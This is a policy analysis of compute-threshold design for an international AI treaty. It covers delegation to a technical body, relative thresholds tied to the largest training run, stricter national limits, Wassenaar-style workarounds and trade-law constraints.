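The legislator at l prefers delegation if the agency's ideal, a, is below l + √((s − l)² + γ²/2), where s is the position of the law and γ is the size of the shock. The legislator at r prefers it if a is above r − √((r − s)² + γ²/2). These ranges always overlap. In the draft's example, with legislators' ideals at 0 and 2, a law at 1.5 and a shock of 0.5, both legislators accept any agency whose ideal is between 1.39 and 1.54.

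The same formulas apply to parties A and B from the earlier examples. Caps are written as exponents and measured in effective compute at the starting year's efficiency. A wants a cap of 23, B wants 25, and the cap is 24. With a shock of 1 in either direction, both parties prefer delegation over a frozen number if the technical body aims for an effect between 23.8 and 24.2.

Better training methods, however, only loosen the effect of a frozen cap. Suppose that effect rises from 24 to 25 with certainty. B gets its ideal in the second period by doing nothing, so it will delegate only to a body that aims for at least 24.3. A, which fears the drift, will accept up to 24.6. A deal is still possible, but the body would have to aim for an effect two to four times looser than that of the present cap. The faster training methods improve, the looser the target B would demand in return for its consent.

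The legislators in the model could not get the same benefit by promising to adjust the law themselves, because whoever gained from the shock would refuse to vote for the correction. Delegation works because the agency already has the authority when the shock comes, and the gridlock that keeps the legislature from changing the law also keeps it from interfering with the agency. Callander and Krehbiel regard this independence as essential to the bargain.

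Under MIRI's clause, the Director-General can correct the cap, but the party that benefits from drift can undo the correction after thirty days. In cases of drift, the model implies that an interim value should last until both Council members agree to replace it.

A temporary danger calls for an order with a firm end date. In the earlier example of an emergency that researchers would need a year to fix, B refused a lower cap because it feared that A would never let the cap rise again. A firm end date removes that fear. Drafters should therefore separate the power to issue emergency orders, which might last a year and then end automatically, from the power to make corrections for measured progress, which would stay in force until replaced.

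Treaty bounds on the agency's discretion also have a mixed effect in the model. They make more agencies acceptable. In the draft's example, legislators will delegate to an agency with an ideal almost anywhere between 1 and 2 if they can restrict its choices. That could help two governments that cannot agree on a neutral Director-General. But the legislator who drafts the bounds will use them to move outcomes closer to her own ideal, even when the others would have accepted an unrestricted agency. The agency can then no longer offset every shock, so everyone bears some of the drift again.

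Several of the model's assumptions fit a compute treaty badly. It assumes that everyone observes the shock exactly, whereas governments would dispute how fast AI methods had improved. It also assumes that the agency needs no budget, nobody can leave, and there are only two periods. The gain from delegation also depends on the legislators' dislike of large misses. If A and B minded each tenfold change in the cap equally, neither would expect to gain from smoother outcomes.

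### How the body could calculate a value

An emergency order will be easier to defend if the technical body has already calculated the new threshold. The body could publish a provisional figure every three months, and a Director-General who had to act quickly would adopt the latest one. If the parties had last agreed on a cap two years earlier, at 10^24 FLOP, the order would replace that cap with a figure no more than about three months old.

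The staff would start with evaluations of models trained near the cap. Scher and colleagues would give them access to copies of any supervised model, including the finished version. The parties would have agreed beforehand on a list of dangerous capabilities and a warning level for each. If the smallest model to reach a warning level took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a cap just below that would be too high, because someone could later improve a slightly smaller model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that post-training improvements are worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Dividing by those factors gives a range for the cap of 3 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

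Next, the staff would separately estimate algorithmic efficiency from all the models they could test, and calculate what cap would restore the original effect. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of between 3 and 10 a year, the cap after two years would be between 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23. The ranges from the two methods overlap between 3 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23, and the body would publish this overlap along with its assumptions. If the ranges did not overlap, at least one of the estimates would be wrong, and the treaty should specify which prevails. The evaluations are the better choice because they measure dangerous capabilities directly.

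A rule in the treaty would then determine which figure in the range applies. It could use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is about 6 × 10^22. A more cautious rule would use the bottom of the range, and a more permissive one would use the top, which is nearly four times higher. Governments would do better to agree on the rule before they know which choice favours them.

The figure would also have to fall within bounds set by the treaty. The last agreed cap is a natural upper bound, and the lower bound depends on what inspectors can enforce. Sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, perform about 4 × 10^22 operations in thirty days at full speed, so such a cluster could not exceed a cap of 5 × 10^22 during a thirty-day order. Over a year the same chips perform 5 × 10^23 operations, so a longer order would need tighter limits on clusters too.

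The staff must count compute the same way at every review. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. Those figures predate reasoning models, whose developers use far more compute after the main run. Under the EU's guidance, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count. If the body switched methods between reviews, its results could show progress that had not occurred.

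Heim and Koessler add that regulators should be able to lift precautionary measures that prove unnecessary. To apply this to an interim value, the technical body would repeat the tests during the value's term. If the warning turned out to have come from a flaw in the test, the body could raise the cap, but no higher than the last agreed value.

### Objections and replies

Companies have reason to influence a body that sets the threshold, and they employ many of the people who know how to run its tests. The body's staff could be biased toward a stricter threshold if their jobs and budgets depended on the danger seeming large. A published method lets outsiders check the result, and two teams from different countries could do the evaluations separately. But even a small bias could make one party prefer a frozen cap. In the symmetric example above, both parties preferred the body only if the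 value it aimed for fell within a range of less than threefold. Treaty bounds would limit the damage a biased body could do.

Some governments would object that they never consented to the new number. Supporters can answer that these governments consented to the method and the bounds when they signed, as governments did with provisional drug controls. American courts may not accept that answer. In a 2006 challenge to US rules on methyl bromide, a federal appeals court held that later decisions of the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce, and warned that treating them as such would raise constitutional problems. An interim cap might therefore bind the United States internationally without binding American companies. Congress could prevent this by passing a statute in advance that requires a US agency to apply any interim value within the treaty's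 bounds.

Governments can also put pressure on the person who signs the order. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, two years after members had re-elected him unanimously. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but he had already lost the post. Under the MIRI draft, dismissal would need the consent of both Council members, which offers some protection. But the Director-General serves four years and can serve four more only if both members agree, so either could punish an unwelcome order by refusing a second term. A single term of seven or eight years would remove that threat, though the treaty would still need default rules for replacing staff.

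The hardest objection to answer is that an interim value might rest on test results that companies regard as trade secrets and on evidence that governments have classified. The MIRI draft lets the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Experts from both countries could repeat the calculation inside a secure facility, while other parties would see only the range and the method. The other parties would have to trust two governments with strong interests in the result.

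Domestic regulators have better tools for getting the data. On 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to model developers, some of them about safety and external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the EU can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers and can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. A treaty body could ask for similar powers over companies, but it could not fine a government for hiding a military project. If that project had found a much more efficient way to train models, the published range would be too high, and only the government responsible would know.

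## Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A technical body that sets interim values has to judge how dangerous models are and how fast methods improve, and governments can dispute both judgements. A relative threshold needs only one measurement, the size of the largest training run to date:

T(t) = M(t)/10^k

The threshold is set k orders of magnitude below M(t), the training compute of the largest run completed by time t. With k = 1 the threshold is a tenth of the largest run's compute, and with k = 2 a hundredth. Once the parties choose k, the threshold moves whenever M(t) does, without a vote, so nobody can freeze it with a veto. If the parties later deadlock over changing k, the threshold keeps moving with the old k.

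The draft AI treaties that give figures for a compute threshold all use fixed ones. The idea of tying the threshold to the largest training run comes from domestic regulation, where a threshold mainly decides who has to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that should rise over time so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems.

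### One update cycle

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, suggest a three-month cycle. At the start of each cycle, the regulator notes the largest existing model. Extra reporting rules then apply to any model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as large. The table applies this rule, with k = 1, to Epoch AI's public estimates.

| Period starting | Largest known run | M (FLOP) | T (FLOP) |
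|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 April 2025 | Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 October 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 × 10^25 |

Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4. In March 2025 it would have to report the run. Grok-3 came out in February, so on 1 April the threshold would rise ninefold and the same run would need no report. If the starting date decides which threshold applies, a developer can avoid the rules by waiting a few weeks. Epoch AI believes that developers can also enlarge a run partway through by adding newly bought chips, with some engineering effort. The treaty should therefore require a report as soon as the expected total passes T.

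### How many models the rule would cover

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models different thresholds would cover by 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and left out 2024 because its entries looked incomplete. They projected that the compute used for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

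They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of the compute, models in the next tenfold band used about 9%, and so on. The largest model's share has varied a lot, so they drew it at random from between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table shows their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

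| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The relative threshold reduces the number of models to inspect by less than the table suggests, because the last row counts one year's models while the other rows count every model so far. For 2028 alone, the medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP and 15 covered by the relative rule, which is still a large difference for a body that has to inspect each run.

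The steady count also follows largely from the method. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it take 90% and average about a third of its size, then

number of models ≈ 2.8/s

The number of models covered depends on how far the largest developer is ahead of the rest, because growth in total compute cancels out. At s = 50% the rule covers about 6 models, and at s = 5% it covers nearly 60. In Kumar and Manning's model, the rule covers 31 models for 2024, twice as many as in later years, because the largest run that year was small relative to total compute. Inspectors would therefore have the most work when several companies train at nearly the same scale.

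Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the model's 90% interval. This is a weak test, because the model was fitted to the same years and the intervals are wide. In 2021, for instance, the model's median was 9 and the actual count was 19. The paper also warns that its database omits many smaller models, and that some parameters rest on about six yearly observations. Epoch AI's separate forecast put the number of models above a tenth of the largest run's compute at 11 in 2030, with scenarios from 3 to 56.

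Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, includes five models from that year with at least a tenth of Grok-3's training compute, one of them still in training, and another five with no compute figure. Five to ten models in half a year is roughly consistent with the forecast's median of 14 for the whole year.

### The largest runs of 2026

The forecast is harder to check for 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary of its findings in September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, although compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, growth at that rate would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either growth slowed sharply or companies stopped publishing enough information to show that it had continued.

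Nobody appears to have published a FLOP estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 AI chips. Chips of that generation have a peak speed of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of peak. If the run took 60 to 180 days, 100,000 such chips would have performed between 2 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 operations. Grok 4's training compute falls inside that range, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra set a record.

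Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but a company's capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of its largest run. A treaty body would have better information if developers complied, because the largest run is always above the threshold T and its developer would have to report it.

### A moving standard in the AI Act

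Heim and Koessler distinguish fixed thresholds, which a regulator updates, from dynamic ones, which change according to a rule, such as staying an order of magnitude below the largest model's training compute. They would let regulators adjust even a dynamic threshold, because people may learn more about which models are risky or society may become better at coping with them. Deadlocked treaty parties could not make that adjustment, so the technical body would need the power to make it.

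Heim and Koessler also find a moving standard in the EU AI Act. The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Heim and Koessler argue that if lawmakers had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. On this reading, the 10^25 FLOP threshold, above which the Act presumes such capabilities, has to change as the most advanced models do.

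The argument is plausible, but the Act contains no formula, and the Commission decides when a revision is necessary. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A fifth of Grok 4's training compute would be about 10^26 FLOP. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities, so a formula based on compute would depart from it whenever the model trained with the most compute was not the most capable.

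### Why the rule suits a trigger and fails as a cap

If the threshold (T) triggers reporting and inspection, the largest training run (M) can keep growing, and T rises with it. Inspectors keep watching the newest and least understood models, while smaller developers no longer have to report.

A cap set by the same formula stays fixed. If no one may train above a tenth of the largest existing run, no lawful run can set a new record, so M stays at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cap stays at 5 × 10^25. As with any fixed cap, better training methods allow more capable models within the limit. Setting k to zero changes the level of the cap but does not make it rise over time.

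Drafters could instead let each new run exceed the record by a set factor, which would limit the speed of growth without stopping it. A factor of 1.5 every three months allows fivefold growth a year, which is the existing trend. A factor of 1.2 over the same interval allows about 2.1-fold growth a year, but if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute at the cap still grows about sixfold.

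Even as a trigger, the rule lets older capabilities fall out of oversight. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor of a each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g. After t years, matching today's best model takes M/g^t, while the trigger has risen to M × a^t/10^k. The two meet after

t = k/log10(a × g) years

With a = 5, g = 3 and k = 1, this takes about ten months, after which a developer could match today's largest model without telling anyone. With k = 2 it takes twenty months. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between relative and absolute thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The relative trigger covers the right runs if the worry is unknown abilities in the newest models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous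 once other companies have trained larger ones.

The trigger also has to fit any cap in the same treaty. The later MIRI draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP, far below existing models. A trigger at a tenth of Grok 4's training compute would be fifty times higher than that cap, so no lawful run could reach it. Drafters could count only runs that start after the treaty takes effect, but a binding cap would soon stop these runs from growing, and the trigger would be fixed again. The rule makes more sense with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path*. With k = 1, the trigger could then rise to 10^26 FLOP before the cap stopped it.

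### Raising and hiding the largest run

One very large run raises the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI's list gives compute figures for 25 models, and 19 of them used less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute. One of the 19, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a week after Grok-3 and was among the best models of its time. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although the uncertainty extends well above T. It would probably not have met the trigger, because a rival had used more compute.

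xAI had commercial reasons for its run, but a government that wanted its companies free of supervision could pay for one on purpose. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At the same price per operation, a run three times as large would cost $1.5 billion and triple the threshold. The resulting model would not have to be any good, since training on repeated data uses as much compute as training on new data. A single company has less reason to do this, because its rivals would enjoy the higher threshold without paying for it.

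Overstating the compute used in a real training run would cost little, and if that run is the largest, any error in its figure carries over directly to the threshold. Inspectors could check the claim against the number of chips and the length of the run, which together limit how many operations were possible. Without those records, they would have to infer compute from test scores, and Epoch AI found that its own estimates of this kind were wrong by an average factor of 2.2.

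Hiding a run has the opposite effect. If a military laboratory secretly trains the largest model in the world, that run escapes supervision, as it would under a fixed threshold. But M is then too low, so every other developer faces a stricter threshold than the parties intended. Inspectors who can verify only some claims should therefore first check those that would raise the threshold.

T also depends on how training compute is counted. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that generated its training data. If the body counted the larger model's compute when it measured the record but not when it assessed new runs, T would be too high.

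### When the largest model is not the best

The formula treats the size of a training run as a sign of capability, but in 2025 size stopped being a reliable sign for OpenAI's models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

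Epoch AI roughly estimates that the post-training methods for reasoning that developers adopted from about September 2024 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance tenfold. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could spare, so OpenAI used a smaller model. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

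When k = 1, the record and the trigger differ by a factor of ten, so a developer whose method cuts compute tenfold could match the largest model with a run that nobody has to report. Because M is the largest run to date, it does not fall when companies turn to smaller models, and T stays at its peak. Epoch AI expected this shift to be temporary because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of total compute, and it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI was right, the problem would have lasted only a year or two, but in that time the relative trigger would have missed some of the best models, which it is meant to catch.

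### Repairs

Averaging across developers reduces the effect of a single run on the threshold. The threshold could be tied to the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the largest runs by each of the five developers with the most compute, instead of to M, the largest run overall. On Epoch AI's figures for completed runs, this mean would have been 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025 and 7.3 × 10^25 after Grok-3, so the threshold would have risen by a factor of 1.9 instead of 9. With the median of the five, it would have risen by a factor of only 1.3, and a government would need to inflate the runs of several developers to move it much further.

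A lag gives inspectors time to notice a suspicious record before it counts. If T depends on the largest run of a year ago, and runs grow fivefold a year, the trigger is one-fifth of what it would be without the lag. Today's best capability then stays under oversight for about seventeen months instead of ten. Unless someone removes an inflated run from the record, however, a lag only postpones its effect.

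**A count-based rule** sets the threshold according to how many runs inspectors can handle. For example, the body could set each period's threshold at the size of the previous year's fifteenth-largest run. One enormous run would hardly change the threshold, because it would move every other run down by only one place. Developers would also know the threshold before they began training, which they would not if the treaty covered the fifteen largest runs of the current year. However, the number fifteen reflects inspection capacity rather than the number of dangerous models, so if forty companies could train such models, most of them would escape supervision.

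**An absolute ceiling** on the trigger would keep capabilities under supervision that the other repairs would release. The treaty could set the trigger at M/10^k or 10^26 FLOP, whichever is lower, so that every run above 10^26 FLOP stays supervised however large the record run becomes. Without the ceiling, if k = 1, the trigger would rise above 10^26 FLOP once someone trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Once the ceiling applied, the number of covered models would grow as it does under any fixed threshold. Better methods would still eventually produce dangerous capabilities with less than 10^26 FLOP, and lowering the ceiling would again need the parties' agreement unless the treaty had scheduled the cuts in advance.

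## Stricter national limits while the treaty is deadlocked

A government that wants a lower compute threshold than the treaty sets may not need anyone's agreement to apply one at home. Many treaties contain a stricter-measures clause, which makes the treaty's limits a minimum standard and lets any party apply tighter ones. France, in a paper published as CITES's *Interpretation of Article XIV, Paragraph 1*, called such clauses common and said they recognise each state's sovereignty over its own resources.

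### Three versions of the clause

The Montreal Protocol has the plainest wording. Under Article 2(11), published in UNEP's *Article 2*, parties "may take more stringent measures than those required by this Article" and the related ones. The 1987 text, also published by UNEP, already included this clause. It also had another default rule, which required consumption of the main ozone-depleting gases to fall to half its 1986 level from July 1998 unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

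CITES (1973), the convention on international trade in endangered species, preserves each party's right to restrict or ban trade in any species, whether or not the convention lists it. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union 2012) attaches conditions to stricter national measures.

| Clause | What a party may tighten | Conditions in the clause |
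|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(11) | Limits on the controlled substances | None |
| CITES, Article XIV(1) | Rules on trade, taking, possession and transport, for listed and unlisted species | None |
| EU treaty, Article 193 | Protective measures that the EU has adopted under its environmental powers | Must be compatible with the EU treaties; the state must notify the Commission |

In a compute treaty, the CITES wording would let a party regulate activities that the treaty does not cover, such as inference, or training runs below the trigger. Article 193's duty to notify is also worth copying. CITES only recommends that parties report their stricter measures and, for foreign species, consult the countries where they live. In *Cooperation Between Parties and Promotion of Multilateral Measures* (2007), the CITES secretariat found that parties did both inconsistently.

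A treaty that only bans runs above a compute threshold may not need a clause allowing stricter national limits, because a government that also bans smaller runs doesn't violate the treaty. The clause matters more if the treaty gives parties rights. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country might join because it expects chips for runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, and its supplier might then refuse to support runs above 10^23. The treaty should specify whether the clause allows that refusal.

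### What changes in a deadlock

In the earlier example of parties A and B, caps are written as exponents and the treaty's cap is stuck at 24. Under a stricter-measures clause, A can immediately limit its own companies to its ideal of 23, while B still needs A's consent to go up to 25. But if A fears a dangerous model no matter where it is trained, A gains little, because B's companies can keep training at 24 and the world's effective limit is the highest that any party allows.

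The clause helps more in year four, when better methods have lowered A's ideal limit to 21 and B's to 23. Each party can cut its own limit without a meeting, so the highest limit anywhere falls from 24 to 23. But A does worse than it would without the clause, when it could get a cap of 22 by proposing it. Once B can move to 23 alone, it has no reason to accept 22. The clause therefore prevents a cap looser than any major party wants, but lets the most permissive of them set the effective limit.

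Each party would also want proof that the other was keeping to its national limit. Inspectors who already measure compute for the treaty could check national limits too, if the treaty lets them.

A government that tightens alone must also consider how soon its rivals would overtake it. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that, on its capability index, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Both estimates are old for such a fast-moving field. They also cover only the time needed to catch up. Overtaking could take longer, because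 a company that had caught up might advance more slowly without an American model to learn from.

These estimates assume that no treaty restrains China. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP still applied there, an American limit of 10^23 would give Chinese companies at most a tenfold advantage in training compute per run. With equally good methods on both sides, American companies would reach each new capability about two years after Chinese companies if methods improved threefold a year, and one year after them if methods improved tenfold. That delay would do American companies serious commercial harm, but less than if they stopped while a rival trained without any limit.

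### What one government can control

A government has the most control over training on its own territory. It can also set conditions for selling AI models in its market, wherever they were trained, and refuse to export chips. It cannot stop a foreign company from training abroad on chips the company already has. A sales ban does little about a foreign military project or a model that anyone can download.

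Companies can respond to a national limit by moving their training abroad. American chip controls provide some evidence of this. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips could still rent them in foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that this remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three quarters of the remote capacity at the end of 2026 would be in Southeast Asia. Those companies were avoiding an export ban, but a company facing a low training cap at home could rent chips abroad in the same way.

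The United States responded in November 2026 with an export rule. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they have reason to know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At full speed, those chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so a government that wanted to enforce such a cap abroad would need a much lower limit. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

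The rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. A national compute limit could likewise apply to domestic companies abroad, though it would not cover their foreign competitors. The treaty would still help, because a company that moved its training to another member country could not exceed the treaty's cap.

### The Wassenaar workaround

Several governments can also tighten their limits together when another member blocks agreement, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have done since 2024. Its 42 members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and each government then decides which exports to license. Since 2022 Russia has used its veto to keep major new items off the lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that the arrangement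 has no procedure for expelling a member, and that any expulsion would need Russia's vote.

Other members therefore adopted similar controls under their own laws:

| In force or announced | Participant | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | France | Quantum computers, advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computers, semiconductors, industrial 3D printing |
| June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computers, advanced semiconductors |
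| July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computers, chipmaking tools, technology for the newest transistors, metal 3D printing |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Chipmaking tools |
| September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computers, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| November 2025 | European Union | Quantum computers, high-performance chips, chipmaking tools |
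| November 2026 | European Union | More data-centre chips and chipmaking tools |

The American rule rewarded countries that adopted similar controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) announced a licence exception for exporting an item to countries with equivalent controls on it. By late 2024, CSIS counted eleven eligible countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, though not all qualified for every item.

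EU law ties the common control list to international commitments, so the EU needed a legal route around the veto. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, on 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed commitments outside Wassenaar's consensus decisions, and the Commission then added the blocked items to the list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives 15 November 2025 as the date they took effect. The member states reported further commitments in April 2026, which led to the additions of November 2026.

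In the meantime, the controls varied within the EU. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven member states with national lists that may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Since goods move freely inside the EU, a company could ship a controlled item to a member state without matching controls and export it from there. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and describes the wider set of Western controls on quantum technology as "largely harmonized, but legally separate".

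Wassenaar kept working on smaller matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated and improved the lists that year, and SIPRI describes incremental changes across the export control regimes. Members used Wassenaar meetings to discuss the quantum and semiconductor controls that they later adopted on their own. Parties to a deadlocked compute treaty could likewise use its technical body to work out a common lower threshold and counting method, even if the body could not adopt them.

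This precedent supports joint limits on chip exports more than joint limits on training. The governments that acted together controlled much of the supply of the goods, so Russia's refusal did limited damage. In a compute treaty, the party that blocks a lower cap would probably host some of the largest training runs, and matching limits adopted by other countries would not apply to those runs.

### Uneven thresholds in domestic law

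Domestic laws already set different compute thresholds. All of them are triggers.

| Law | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
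| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |

The two state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress can decide whether a federal standard allows stricter state ones. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about three times as many models will have passed it by the end of 2026. The EU rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trains the model, so an American developer can avoid them only by staying out of that market.

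Counting methods differ too. The EU adds fine-tuning compute to a model's total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Governments that adopt the same stricter number should therefore agree on how to count compute, or their limits will still differ.

These laws are weak evidence of whether companies would move to escape a cap, because they require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents, which costs far less than giving up a training run.

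### Protectionism and trade law

A stricter limit can also protect local companies from competition. When the CITES secretariat reviewed stricter national measures in 2007, it listed the competitiveness of local producers among governments' motives. Some governments had banned imports of live wild birds on conservation or health grounds, and the bans also helped domestic breeders. In reports for 2003–04, 75% of the reporting parties had stricter conditions for trade and 60% had stricter rules on taking animals or plants from the wild. With a compute threshold, a government whose companies had fallen behind might set a limit that only foreign companies had passed and ban the sale of any model trained above it.

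Other governments could challenge such bans at the WTO. Trade rules generally forbid bans on importing or exporting goods, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting human life and essential security. Similar exceptions apply to services. In the closest case, the United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version, after the United States had made real efforts to reach an agreement.

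A government that first sought a lower cap through the treaty could cite that attempt as evidence of good faith. It would also have to hold its own companies to the same limit. Retaliation may be a greater danger than a WTO ruling, since a government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. SIPRI reports that since 2023 China has extended its export controls to critical minerals and related technologies, first in response to American technology restrictions and later in response to tariffs.

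### Bargaining chips and imitation

A government that lowers its limit first gives up something it could have traded. If A has already restricted its companies to 23, it cannot offer that restriction to B in return for a lower treaty cap. A could make its limit conditional, so that it ends after a year unless B matches it. But the EU made a similar conditional offer on climate in 2007, promising to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never moved to the higher target.

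The American licence exception gave countries a more immediate reason to adopt matching controls, because their companies could then import controlled items without waiting for a licence. A compute coalition could similarly offer its members easier access to chips. SIPRI warns, however, that using export controls to bargain, as the second Trump administration has done in trade talks with China, erodes the trust that cooperation depends on.

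Supporters of early action reply that others often copy the first standard. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow Wassenaar's lists without being members, according to CSIS. New York amended its AI law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, although neither state adopted the EU's lower threshold. But copying a control list or a reporting rule is a fairly small burden, while a government that copied a lower cap would have to stop its own companies from training models that their rivals could still build.

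## Whether a deadlocked threshold should tighten or loosen

Stricter national limits bind only developers in the countries that adopt them, so the treaty's default rule still sets how large everyone else's training runs may be. Drafters therefore have to choose whether a compute threshold should tighten or loosen while the parties disagree. This choice is hard to discuss because the same rule can tighten a threshold by one measure and loosen it by another.

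### Tighter or looser than what

The table shows a cap of 10^24 FLOP over a five-year deadlock, assuming methods improve threefold a year. The last column starts from MIRI's estimate that a run costs a million dollars and applies Epoch AI's projection that chip performance per dollar will improve 1.3-fold a year.

| Default rule | Cap after five years (FLOP) | Effective compute at the cap | Cost of a run at the cap |
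|---|---|---|---|
| Number frozen | 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | $270,000 |
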